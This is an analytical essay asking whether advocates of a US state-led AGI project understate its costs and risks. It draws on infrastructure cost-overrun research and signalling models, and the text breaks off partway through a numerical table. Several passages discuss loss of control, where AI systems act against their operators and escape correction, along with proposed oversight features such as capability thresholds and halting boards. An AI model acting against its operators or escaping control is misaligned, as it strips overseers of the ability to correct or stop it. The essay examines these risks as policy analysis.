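# Do advocates of a state-led AGI project have incentives to understate its costs and risks?

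## What is a state-led AGI project, and what counts as understating its cost or risk?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. In a state-led AGI project, a government directs and largely funds its development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made such a project its first recommendation to Congress. Advocates are the people and organisations that publicly support a state-led project, whatever their reasons. Some of them would gain contracts, authority, or orders for chips and electricity, so they may have reason to understate the project's cost or risks.

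Definitions of AGI vary, and the commission's own wording is ambiguous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, refer in one place to systems that exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every activity of strategic importance. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. A programme that stops at human level would have different costs and risks from one that continues to superintelligence, so nobody can check an estimate without knowing which programme it describes.

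A government can lead such a project in several ways:

- It can sign multiyear contracts with existing AI companies, which keep their staff and laboratories and deliver what the state orders.
- It can form a public-private partnership, in which state and companies share the funding and the decisions.
- It can gather the leading efforts into a single centralised project under one management.
- It can own the whole enterprise outright, including the laboratories, the computers and the finished system.

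The project's form determines who pays for cost overruns and who answers for an accident. Advocates do not always say which form they mean, and Barnett and Scher complain that earlier accounts of such scenarios are often vague. In their own version, a centralised "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They draw this scenario from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

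The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and dozens of other things, but the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She quotes the commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison is attractive because the US Army took charge of the work in 1942 and had a working bomb by the summer of 1945, with ready access to scientists and scarce materials and very little public argument over the cost. Advocates who invoke it suggest a rival, a deadline and a precedent for heavy spending, but they are relying on a single project that people remember because it worked.

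### Dollars, safety and politics

People who argue about the cost of a state-led AGI project often mean different things by "cost". Dollar cost is what the state and its partners spend on chips, buildings, power, salaries and security. Safety risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from the project's own systems or conduct. It includes accidents, theft of the system, misuse, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

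Political risks can arise even if the AGI works exactly as its builders intended. Whoever controls a successful AGI project might use it to entrench themselves in power. A rival state that expects to lose the race might attack or sabotage the project, or neglect safety in its own.

Understating a project's dollar cost can increase its safety risk, since managers may later cover the shortfall with money meant for safety. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, cites the American space shuttle, where analysts have linked budgets that made the programme look cheaper than it was to skimped safety upgrades and the deaths of seven astronauts aboard Columbia in 2003.

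Any figure for risk also needs a comparison. Absolute risk is the danger a project creates; relative risk is the difference between that danger and the danger without the project. Barnett and Scher rate several futures, among them the national project and a "light-touch" world in which private companies carry on much as they do now:

| Risk | US national project | Light-touch world |
|---|---|---|
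| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse | Low | High |
| War | High | Mid |
| Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime | High | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of two opponents of a national project, based on their own analysis. Both want the world to build the means to halt AI development. The scale is also coarse, so two "high" ratings may hide a real difference. Still, by the ratings in the top row, an advocate could be right to say that the project adds nothing to the risk of losing control, yet leave a listener believing that the project is safe.

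### A low number, an omission, a narrow definition

To understate a cost or risk is to estimate it below what the evidence supports, leave it out, or define it so narrowly that most of it is excluded. The standard is the evidence available at the time, so a careful forecast can turn out too low without being an understatement.

The most obvious way to understate a risk is to give too low a number. For example, an advocate might put the chance of losing control of an AGI system at one in a thousand when the available test results and expert judgements support one in twenty. An advocate might also omit a cost, as in a proposal that budgets for chips and electricity but not for protecting the finished model from theft. A narrow definition is harder to spot because every statement in the document may be true. For example, a plan might define "security risk" as theft by foreign spies, which would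 exclude the risk of a system acting against its own operators.

All of these have happened in ordinary construction. When Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, first sold shares, it told investors that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances in construction. Flyvbjerg puts the overrun at 80 per cent for construction and 140 per cent for financing. The construction estimate was too low, and even an accurate figure for construction cost can leave out a large part of the bill, such as financing.

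*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) describes a form of omission known as "salami tactics", in which promoters introduce a project's components and risks one slice at a time to keep the price looking low for as long as possible. The paper's examples include safety and environmental concerns. A project is more likely to survive its early stages if its promoters ignore these concerns, even though someone will have to deal with them later.

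### Why estimates come out low

An estimate can be too low for different reasons, and the number alone is not enough to tell which one applies. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately giving decision-makers a false or slanted estimate to win approval. Optimism bias is sincerely expecting a plan to go better than comparable plans have gone. Selection can also make the estimates for chosen projects too low, even if estimates for all proposed projects are accurate on average. Decision-makers pick the projects that look cheap, and some of those look cheap only because their estimates happened to be too low.

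Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that is a clear case of optimism bias, because the people in it had no funder to impress and misled only themselves. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many more months the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. He said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

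Selection can produce cost overruns even when the estimates are honest. Suppose ten tunnels would each cost $100 million, and engineers who overestimate as often as they underestimate put five at $80 million and five at $120 million. If a government builds only the five with the lower estimates, each will run 25 per cent over budget, and the government will never discover that the engineers overestimated the other five.

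Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove the general case in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y its forecast payoff, and suppose forecasts are right on average across all candidates, so that E(Y − X) = 0. The state tends to go ahead when Y exceeds some threshold c, though other considerations can also affect the decision. Among the projects that go ahead, the average of Y − X is then greater than zero, so payoffs fall short of forecasts on average. Raising c increases the average shortfall because a higher threshold selects more strongly for overestimates. The selected projects are still better on average than a random draw, provided the forecasts carry some information.

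An AGI project would be a one-off rather than chosen from a list, but Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that unusual projects, too, have usually passed through a long screening before the public hears of them. Advocates may be selected in a similar way, because people who judge an AGI project to be safe are more likely to campaign for one than people who judge it dangerous. The average advocate's estimate of the risk would then be lower than the average informed estimate, even if every advocate reported their true beliefs, and the average opponent's would be higher.

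### The dispute over public works

The best-known evidence on low cost estimates comes from roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected 258 such projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion, and compared the final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of the projects. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, 45 per cent for rail and 20 per cent for roads.

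They inferred from this pattern that promoters lie. Honest mistakes, they argued, should include overestimates as well as underestimates, but these were overwhelmingly underestimates. Estimates also hadn't improved in 70 years, and they thought a whole profession would have learned from its mistakes by then if the cause were poor technique or optimism. That left incentives as the explanation, since low estimates win approval and the penalties for being wrong are slight. They concluded that underestimation is "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", but wrote that they had not supplied final proof, which would require asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

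Researchers have interviewed a small number of people who worked on transport projects about their forecasts. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, spoke to people who had worked on transit schemes, and they described "cooking" forecasts until their superiors were satisfied with the numbers. In a later British study, reported by Flyvbjerg, a local transport planner said that planners often know the real costs but also know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

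In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed the inference, writing that no evidence supported a causal claim about delusion or deception and that "error or lie" was a false choice. They blamed overruns on changes of scope and the complexity of large projects. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, and preferred to measure from the budget at the signing of contracts, a later baseline that yields smaller overruns.

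Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied sharply in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that the contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project had sound information. They agreed that scope changes, but said planners know this and still underestimate by how much. They added that a larger set of 2,062 projects had confirmed the original result. As evidence of intent, they cited the planners who had admitted on the record to shading their figures. They also described delusion and deception as complementary explanations, a milder position than in 2002, when the original trio rejected optimism as a primary cause. The critics Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) maintained in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the data behind the psychological explanation were artefacts of method.

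The critics have the stronger case on what the numbers can prove, and Eliasson and Fosgerau give the clearest reason. Selection alone can make honest estimates look biased, so a lopsided set of overruns cannot establish that anybody lied. The 2018 reply repeats the argument that honest errors would scatter more or less evenly, which the selection model had already undercut. Eliasson and Fosgerau still accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. That evidence is the testimony, which shows that some planners skewed their figures but cannot show how much of the average overrun they account for. Wachs himself acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

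Eliasson (2024), in a newer Swedish study, *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 investments through successive national plans and found that cost estimates rose mainly during planning. They rose by an average of 28 per cent for projects passing from the early to the late planning stage, but by only about 7 per cent between the final go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases drove the average. Eliasson blames lock-in. Governments rarely cancel a project once it enters the plan, however much its estimated cost rises, and this rewards anyone who can keep the first estimate low. He also finds that researchers still don't agree on the main causes of overruns. A state that committed to AGI based on a rough initial plan would be making the kind of early decision he warns against.

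It is one claim that advocates have an incentive to understate costs or risks, another that they acted on it, and a third that their estimate is wrong. Each needs different evidence. Knowing who gains from approval is enough to establish an incentive. Showing that someone acted on it takes testimony or documents, such as an earlier, higher version of the same estimate. Whether the estimate is wrong depends on the facts about the project, regardless of who produced it. Wachs met a young planner who had estimated that a rail extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to find twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought would secure a federal grant. She had a strong career incentive to comply but refused, and he then asked her superior to give the job to someone else.

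## What do the proposals themselves say about cost and risk?

Nobody can yet compare the final bill for an AGI project with its first estimate, as Flyvbjerg did for railways and tunnels, but readers can check whether advocates published an estimate. The best-known proposal, the 2024 recommendation to Congress, contains neither a cost figure nor a safety condition. Two other advocates, writing on their own behalf, estimated a very high cost and discussed the dangers openly.

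### The 2024 recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American national security. Its 12 commissioners advise Congress, but their advice is not binding. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners chose as the most important. The first of those ten is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

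The commissioners define AGI in a single sentence as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an ordinary professional at everything would meet the first standard but not the second. The executive summary uses the verb "surpass", but the newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *questions unasked and unanswered*, and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted the report as saying "usurp". With either verb, Congress could not tell from this definition when the programme was complete.

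One of the commissioners' two specific recommendations is to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". American agencies normally depend on money that Congress appropriates year by year. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to several years of purchases, which gives the supplier a reason to build new capacity. If the agency pulls out early, it may owe a cancellation payment. The authority could therefore make the programme more expensive to halt, including for safety reasons.

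The other action is for the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in what the commissioners call the AI ecosystem. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules that determine which orders a supplier must fill first. Orders with the lower of the system's two ratings, DO, take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. If a manufacturer has promised electrical transformers to a hospital, an army depot with a DO rating and an AI data centre with a DX rating, and cannot meet all three delivery dates, it must supply the data centre first, then the depot, then the hospital.

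The hospital and the depot would bear the cost of that waiting, which would never appear in the AGI programme's budget. The cost would depend on which items received the rating. The recommendation does not list them, and an "ecosystem" could include everything from chips to cooling equipment and power lines.

The recommendation also includes no funding amount, deadline, estimate of the danger or conditions for slowing or stopping the programme. Anna Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story on the report's release, that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The executive summary adds little. Its chapter on emerging technologies compares the United States and China on chips, cloud computing, AI models and data, but does not mention AGI.

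All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but it also covers Hong Kong, consumer goods and the Middle East, so the vote is not evidence that all 12 had studied the case for an AGI project. According to the letter accompanying the report, the commissioners also agreed on which ten recommendations mattered most, and the AGI project is one of them. That agreement is closer to an endorsement of the project, but it doesn't show how they weighed the risks.

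### How the commission treats cost and side effects elsewhere

The missing dollar figure has an innocent explanation: the commission seldom estimates the cost of what it recommends. In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commissioners ask for "significant funding" for quantum computing, additional funds for the power grid, and whatever appropriations the Space Force needs to achieve superiority over China, all without naming a sum. Congress has its own budget office to estimate the cost of a bill once it is drafted.

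In *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the 2025 report, the host asked Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, whether measures on supply chains would need a bill worth tens of billions of dollars. "None of these things run on fairy dust," Kuiken replied. "They all run on money." He gave no amount. When discussing another proposal, a new agency for sanctions and export controls, he said Congress would decide whether to provide more resources. An adviser who leaves funding decisions to Congress will omit the price of a cheap proposal as readily as that of an expensive one, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone wanted to make an AGI project look affordable.

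The missing safety condition is harder to explain this way, because the commissioners asked about side effects and safety elsewhere in the same list. They wanted a task force on export controls to maximise the controls' effect while minimising harm to the American and allied economies. They also wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate whether the safety certificates on Chinese consumer products and medical devices were reliable.

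The commissioners could have written a similar sentence asking for an independent assessment of the AGI programme's dangers before the first contract, without knowing what the assessment would find. But export controls and product safety were familiar subjects with known complaints, while the AGI project was a new idea. The commissioners may have given it less thought, which would be careless but would not show that they meant to hide anything.

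### What the commissioners told Axios

In February 2025 Axios, an American news site, published an edited interview about the recommendation with Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair. Kuiken had worked in Congress for two decades, including as senior national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer. The proposal seems to have been his, since he mentions in the interview "when I put this idea on the table".

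He recalled telling his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument doesn't depend on evidence that China is racing to AGI. Because it calls for acting as though a rival may be close, a lack of intelligence about Chinese progress can't count against it. It also leaves little room for a pause, since the rival could always be about to overtake.

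Kuiken said that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. His description covers the broad form of the project, but not who would pay if a contractor's system caused an accident or whether the government could order a contractor to stop.

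Axios then asked Kuiken how the commission had factored in warnings about loss of control, and whether he thought the concern was real. He answered that most people would rather the United States government had the capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront and discuss.

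Kuiken's first point, a preference for American over Chinese ownership, addresses misuse by China, but the interviewer had asked about a system that its own operators could not control. If such a system escaped, American ownership would be no reassurance. The argument would address loss of control if it claimed that the Chinese government would build AGI anyway and take less care over it. Kuiken didn't make that claim in the published excerpt, and it would need evidence about both countries' safety practices.

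In his second point, he admits that the risks exist. He gave no estimate of them, so it would be unfair to accuse him of underestimating them, but he put the discussion of risk after the decision to start. Axios edited and condensed the conversation, so he may have said more than it printed.

Axios observed that the administration and Congress were pulling away from regulating AI, and asked whether a race towards AGI called for something more robust. Schriver answered that he thought the administration wanted to "unleash" companies but was not completely opposed to rules as things unfolded. He said the absence of regulation did not concern him at that point, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead. Of the two dangers, he judged falling behind to be worse, but he did not say how likely either was. Axios did not ask about money in any of the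 four questions it published.

### What happened to the recommendation

The commission did not repeat the proposal in its public list for 2025. That list begins with a call for a single agency to run sanctions and export controls. AI appears mainly in proposals about chips and robots. For instance, the commission wants advanced chips to carry tracking technology and Chinese customers to rent certain chips through the cloud instead of buying them.

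The item on the 2025 list most like the AGI project is "Quantum First", a national goal for the United States to achieve an advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The commissioners write that, for this recommendation, they presume China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably concealing its most advanced work. Kuiken had made much the same argument for AGI. However, the quantum goal is more concrete because it sets a date and names three fields in which success or failure could be judged.

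The commission may not have abandoned the AGI project in 2025. Its eighth recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, appears only in a classified annex. That description would fit an AGI programme, but also many other things. If the commissioners did drop the idea, the public list gives no reason, whether cost, danger or lack of interest in Congress.

By the time USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, Schriver had become chair of the commission and Kuiken vice chair. Two of the report's ten chapters deal with technology. One covers how China collects and uses data, and the other covers its efforts to control each layer of AI production, from silicon wafers to the trained model. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news article, says the report makes 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, and focuses on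 AI, chips and data security.

Kuiken's priorities seem to have moved towards data. In August 2026 the commission had published a paper on China's treatment of data as a national asset, and he told Reuters that he wanted Congress to draw up a national data strategy. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), which relayed the interview on the Chinese site Guancha (观察者网), reports that he called this the commission's most important recommendation. In November *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), on the Taiwanese newspaper site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), picked out measures to protect sensitive data, strengthen semiconductor production and help Taiwan withstand Chinese pressure. It did not mention an AGI programme, but it described only three of the 30 recommendations, so the proposal may have been among the rest.

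### Advocates who gave a figure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, five months before the commission's report. The series of essays covers how soon AGI might arrive and what the American government should do about it. Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it because he thinks no start-up can be trusted to guard or command a technology with such military importance.

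He is open about both the cost and the risk. He estimates that by about 2030 a single cluster of computers for training AI could cost more than $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of the electricity that the United States produces. He also writes that nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people, and that failure could be catastrophic. He thinks researchers can solve the problem, but fears that they will run out of time if AI systems begin to automate AI research and progress suddenly accelerates.

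He proposes that the United States build a healthy lead over China and use part of it for safety if necessary. The project could then slow down, but only while it was ahead. If China were only a month behind, the time available for safety would shrink just when the pressure to take risks was greatest. Even if all his warnings are correct, the plan includes nothing that would stop the project if it were losing.

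Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a less nationalistic version. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could govern advanced AI. The last, a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, would carry out the largest training runs, in which developers build a model by having it process enormous quantities of data.

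Belfield estimates the scale of such a run from past growth. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ computing operations to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵, or 10,000 times as many, to train GPT-4. Another 10,000-fold increase, which he considers possible by 2030, would bring the figure to 2 × 10²⁹. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He puts the cumulative investment at hundreds of billions of dollars.

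This estimate covers only the computing, whoever paid for it. The partnership would also have to pay for staff and extensive security. Belfield says the estimate assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and that his scenarios would be much less compelling if that stopped being true. The high figure supports his case because it would mean that only the richest companies and states could afford the largest training runs.

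He says a partnership "could be" safer, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by a technology giant or by one country alone, but he does not put a number on the difference. Under his plan for regulating AI companies within each country, regulators could eventually have to approve training runs in advance, and a run should not happen unless they were satisfied that the risks were low enough. He compares this with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. For the partnership itself, he outlines a pilot project, with any further investment to depend on the results.

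### A stopping rule without a risk estimate

The commission could have set a stopping condition without knowing how dangerous AGI would be, as Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) shows in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks how it could limit the danger if it did. She warns that a project without enough caution or security might damage national security more than the status quo would.

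She begins by noting that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to make AI systems that are more capable than people behave as intended, and cites a statement by Anthropic that the difficulty could lie anywhere between very easy and impossible. Trial and error may not work, since losing control of such a system would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. She concludes that the project's leaders must remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they receive compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely.

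Under her procedure for finding out, technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for halting work, to give the leaders some warning. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and a monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A board of technical experts, given legal powers by Congress, could refuse permission to train the next model.

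The thresholds are the weak part of the plan. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the science of testing AI models is immature and that AI companies' own safety frameworks often leave the critical levels undefined. A government project would have the same difficulty, and she wants it to make better tests an early research priority and to set very conservative thresholds in the meantime. Congress could still have required all of this without knowing whether the chance of disaster was one in ten or one in a million. Including it would have added only a few lines to the recommendation, so leaving it out is more revealing than leaving out a probability.

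### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing government programme to a "Manhattan Project for AI" is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its purpose is to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI. Huxiu (虎嗅网), a Chinese technology site, reports in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. American officials have compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project.

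The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications and on 22 July 2026 announced the first 278 projects. They include work on nuclear fusion, new materials and the evolution of the universe. Prometheus differs most from ordinary laboratory research. It received $60 million over three years to develop a nuclear reactor system that AI helps to design, build and run. Federal commitments to Genesis as a whole exceed $5 billion, and the department has secured more than $800 million from partners. Microsoft, for example, has promised $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits.

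These sums are no guide to the cost of an AGI project. Even if Belfield's "hundreds of billions" meant only $200 billion, $5 billion would be 2.5 per cent of it. Genesis and an AGI project are easy to confuse because both are compared to the Manhattan Project, and someone who took Genesis for the first instalment of an AGI programme would badly underestimate the cost of the rest. Huxiu's account contains no sign that officials have encouraged this mistake.

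Genesis does have a way to end projects that disappoint. The first phase lasts nine months, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the main participants, expects only about a tenth of the projects to reach the second. Some scientists worry that nine months is too short for basic research and will favor projects that produce quick results. Because the process tests for scientific promise, it would not necessarily catch a project that was succeeding but dangerous.

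### How the documents compare

The table sets out the main statements in each source. Only the first four rows concern people who support an AGI project.

| Source | Cost figure | Safety estimate | Who would bear the harm | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC, 2024 AGI recommendation | None | None | Not stated | None |
| Kuiken's published answers to Axios | None | "Definitely risks", with no size | Not stated | None |
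| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Over $1 trillion for one computing cluster, around 2030 | Control unsolved; failure could be catastrophic | Potentially everyone | Use part of a lead over China for safety |
| Belfield | Hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, by 2030 | A partnership could be safer than the alternatives | Threats to national and international security | Regulators could block companies' riskiest training runs |
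| Hastings-Woodhouse | Her subject is safety, not budgeting | Difficulty unknown; project staff to estimate probabilities at each stage | Potentially everyone, with extinction among the risks | Halt at thresholds set in advance |
| Genesis Mission, as Huxiu describes it | Over $5 billion in federal commitments | None | Basic research, some scientists fear | Most projects end after a short first phase |

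The only clear case of understatement in these proposals is an omission by the commission, which left out both the cost and the danger. Kuiken's interview explains some of the reasoning but comes from the same body, so it isn't a second independent case. Aschenbrenner and Belfield each gave a cost so large that it would be odd to accuse them of making the project look cheap.

Three proposals are too few to establish what advocates usually do. They are also the ones that attracted attention or set out an argument, and private briefings to officials might look quite different. Aschenbrenner and Belfield had room to explain themselves at length, while the commissioners were compressing a programme into a few lines for legislators. But the short official version is the one that asks Congress for money, and a legislator who relied on it would learn which companies should get contracts and priority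 supplies without learning what the programme might cost or when it should stop.

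## When does an advocate gain from giving a low figure?

An advocate gains from giving a low figure if it helps win approval for the project, and is harmed only if someone later finds the error and traces it back to the advocate. The people who hear the figure usually cannot check it. Congress would have to approve an AGI project before anyone had built it, using estimates from people who want it approved.

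### From the builder to the taxpayer

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a board of directors, relies on an agent, such as a chief executive, who knows more about the work and has different interests. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives the example of a city planning a new tunnel. Taxpayers rely on the state government to spend their money well, the state government relies on the city for a forecast, and the city relies on consultants and contractors. The city has the best information, but its tunnel is competing with other projects for the state's money, so it has an incentive to understate costs and risks. Its consultants want the project to go ahead and want the city to hire them again.

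An AGI project would have a similar chain, from AI companies and their suppliers through a government department to Congress and the voters. Small reductions at each level would add up. If people at three levels each took a tenth off the figure they received, a true cost of $100 billion would reach Congress as about $73 billion.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues identify several conditions that make deception more likely. One is a cautious principal, which gives the agent more reason to hide risks. A legislature that became stricter about danger without getting better at measuring it might therefore receive lower estimates. Another is that projects outlast terms of office. A large infrastructure project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, while a standard term is four. A third is shared responsibility, which makes it hard to hold any one person to account.

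The Sydney Opera House shows that an error can become public without hurting the person responsible. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, published a budget of seven million Australian dollars to win approval before an election, and building started in 1959 without finished drawings. According to Bob Carr, a later premier, Cahill told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. From 1960, every 10 per cent increase in the budget required parliament to amend the law, so the overruns were public. The building still opened ten years late and cost 102 million dollars. Its architect, Jørn Utzon, took the blame. His son says the published budget was an eighth of the real one.

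Transport funding offers a rough test of whether competition for money affects forecasts. Rail schemes typically compete with one another for grants, while highway agencies typically receive a block of money to divide among their roads. In a study of the stated reasons for inaccurate traffic forecasts on 234 rail and road projects, deliberate slanting was a main cause for 25 per cent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Flyvbjerg reports that, on average, railways carried 51 per cent fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5 per cent more vehicles. But road planners also get more practice, because governments build roads more often. Road projects still ran over budget, so competition for grants can't be the whole explanation.

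### Why advocates may be vague

Suppose an advocate can say anything without penalty, and the approver knows that the advocate wants the project more than a neutral person would. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the approver can still learn. The approver can't count on exact, honest figures, because an advocate who expected to be believed would shade them. At best, the advocate reveals which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the approver learns more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

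For example, suppose a project's safety is scored from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no danger), with every score equally likely beforehand. The approver wants the level of support to equal the score, and the advocate always wants it to be 0.1 higher. The most the approver can learn from the advocate is whether the score is above or below 0.3. The approver then chooses the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above". If the score is exactly 0.3, the advocate wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The advocate therefore prefers 0.65 when the score is higher than 0.3 and 0.15 when it is lower, and so has a reason to be truthful in both cases. If the advocate wants 0.25 more than the approver, the approver can't learn anything from what the advocate says.

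Kuiken's remark to Axios that there were "definitely risks along the way" is vague, since it rules out only a risk of zero. But people also talk this way when they have no idea how large a risk is.

In theory, vagueness leaves the approver less informed but not fooled. In a lecture on these models, *Modeling Strategic Communication*, Crawford (2017) explains that both sides would do better on average if the speaker could commit to telling the truth. He also describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that is less reassuring about listeners. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a second player, who then chose a number that determined both players' payoffs. The second player did best by matching the true number, while the first wanted the second to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher, depending on the version of the game.

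When the gap was 2, the receiver should have ignored the message and always chosen 3. But when the players' interests differed, senders were more truthful than the theory predicts, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. Receivers usually chose too high a number, so exaggeration worked, at least in the laboratory.

### When lying is costly

Lying usually has a downside for advocates. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008), this downside grows faster and faster as the lie gets bigger. It might be the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. Speakers exaggerate anyway, and listeners expect it and discount what they hear. This puts pressure on honest speakers to exaggerate too, because listeners would also discount the truth.

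When lying has severe consequences for the speaker, claims are close to the truth, and when it has almost none, nearly everyone makes the most favorable claim available. In between, speakers with bad news exaggerate by different amounts, so a listener can still work out the truth from what they say. Speakers with better news all make the most favorable claim, because they cannot exaggerate any further. A risk cannot be lower than zero, so in a debate about AGI that claim would be that the danger is negligible, and advocates of both safe and moderately dangerous projects would make it.

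In Kartik's example, b is the gap between what the speaker and the listener want, and k sets how much the speaker loses by lying. The proportion of speakers whose claims reveal the exact truth is at most 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)). This limit is 37 per cent when k equals b, and 90 per cent when k is ten times as large as b.

Kartik also considers speakers who can choose to stay silent. His listener knows that the speaker has the information and, in the outcome he studies, assumes the worst about anyone who withholds it, so speakers gain nothing by silence. By that logic, Congress should have treated the commission's missing risk estimate as a very bad sign if it knew that the commissioners had one, but they may never have had one.

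Crawford's lecture includes a real case from the technology-stock bubble. Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, rated internet companies from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and gave none of them a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. The bank was seeking business from one of these companies, an online marketing firm called LifeMinders. Blodget kept a favourable public rating on its stock as the price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, while disparaging it in a private email to colleagues. He was later banned from the securities industry for life and fined millions of dollars. The ratings alone could have been honest optimism, but the email showed that he did not believe them.

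### A small model

The following model is the author's illustration, with invented numbers. It has five quantities:

- g is the size of the understatement, in steps of ten percentage points. If g = 1, the figure is 10 per cent below what the evidence supports; if g = 10, it is zero or missing.
- V is the value of approval to the advocate.
- s is the increase in the probability of approval for each step of understatement.
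- d is the chance of detection, meaning that someone finds the error and the advocate pays for it.
- K sets the scale of the penalty.

The advocate's payoff from understating is:

V·s·g − d·K·g²/2

The first term is the expected gain. The second is the expected penalty, which quadruples when the understatement doubles. Kartik gives a similar justification for his lying cost: a fixed chance of detection, with penalties that grow faster than the lie. The payoff is highest where one more step would add as much to the expected penalty as to the expected gain, so V·s = d·K·g. The best choice is therefore:

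g = V·s/(d·K)

Let V = 100, s = 0.01 and K = 2. The table shows how the best understatement changes with the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection (d) | Best understatement | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Net payoff |
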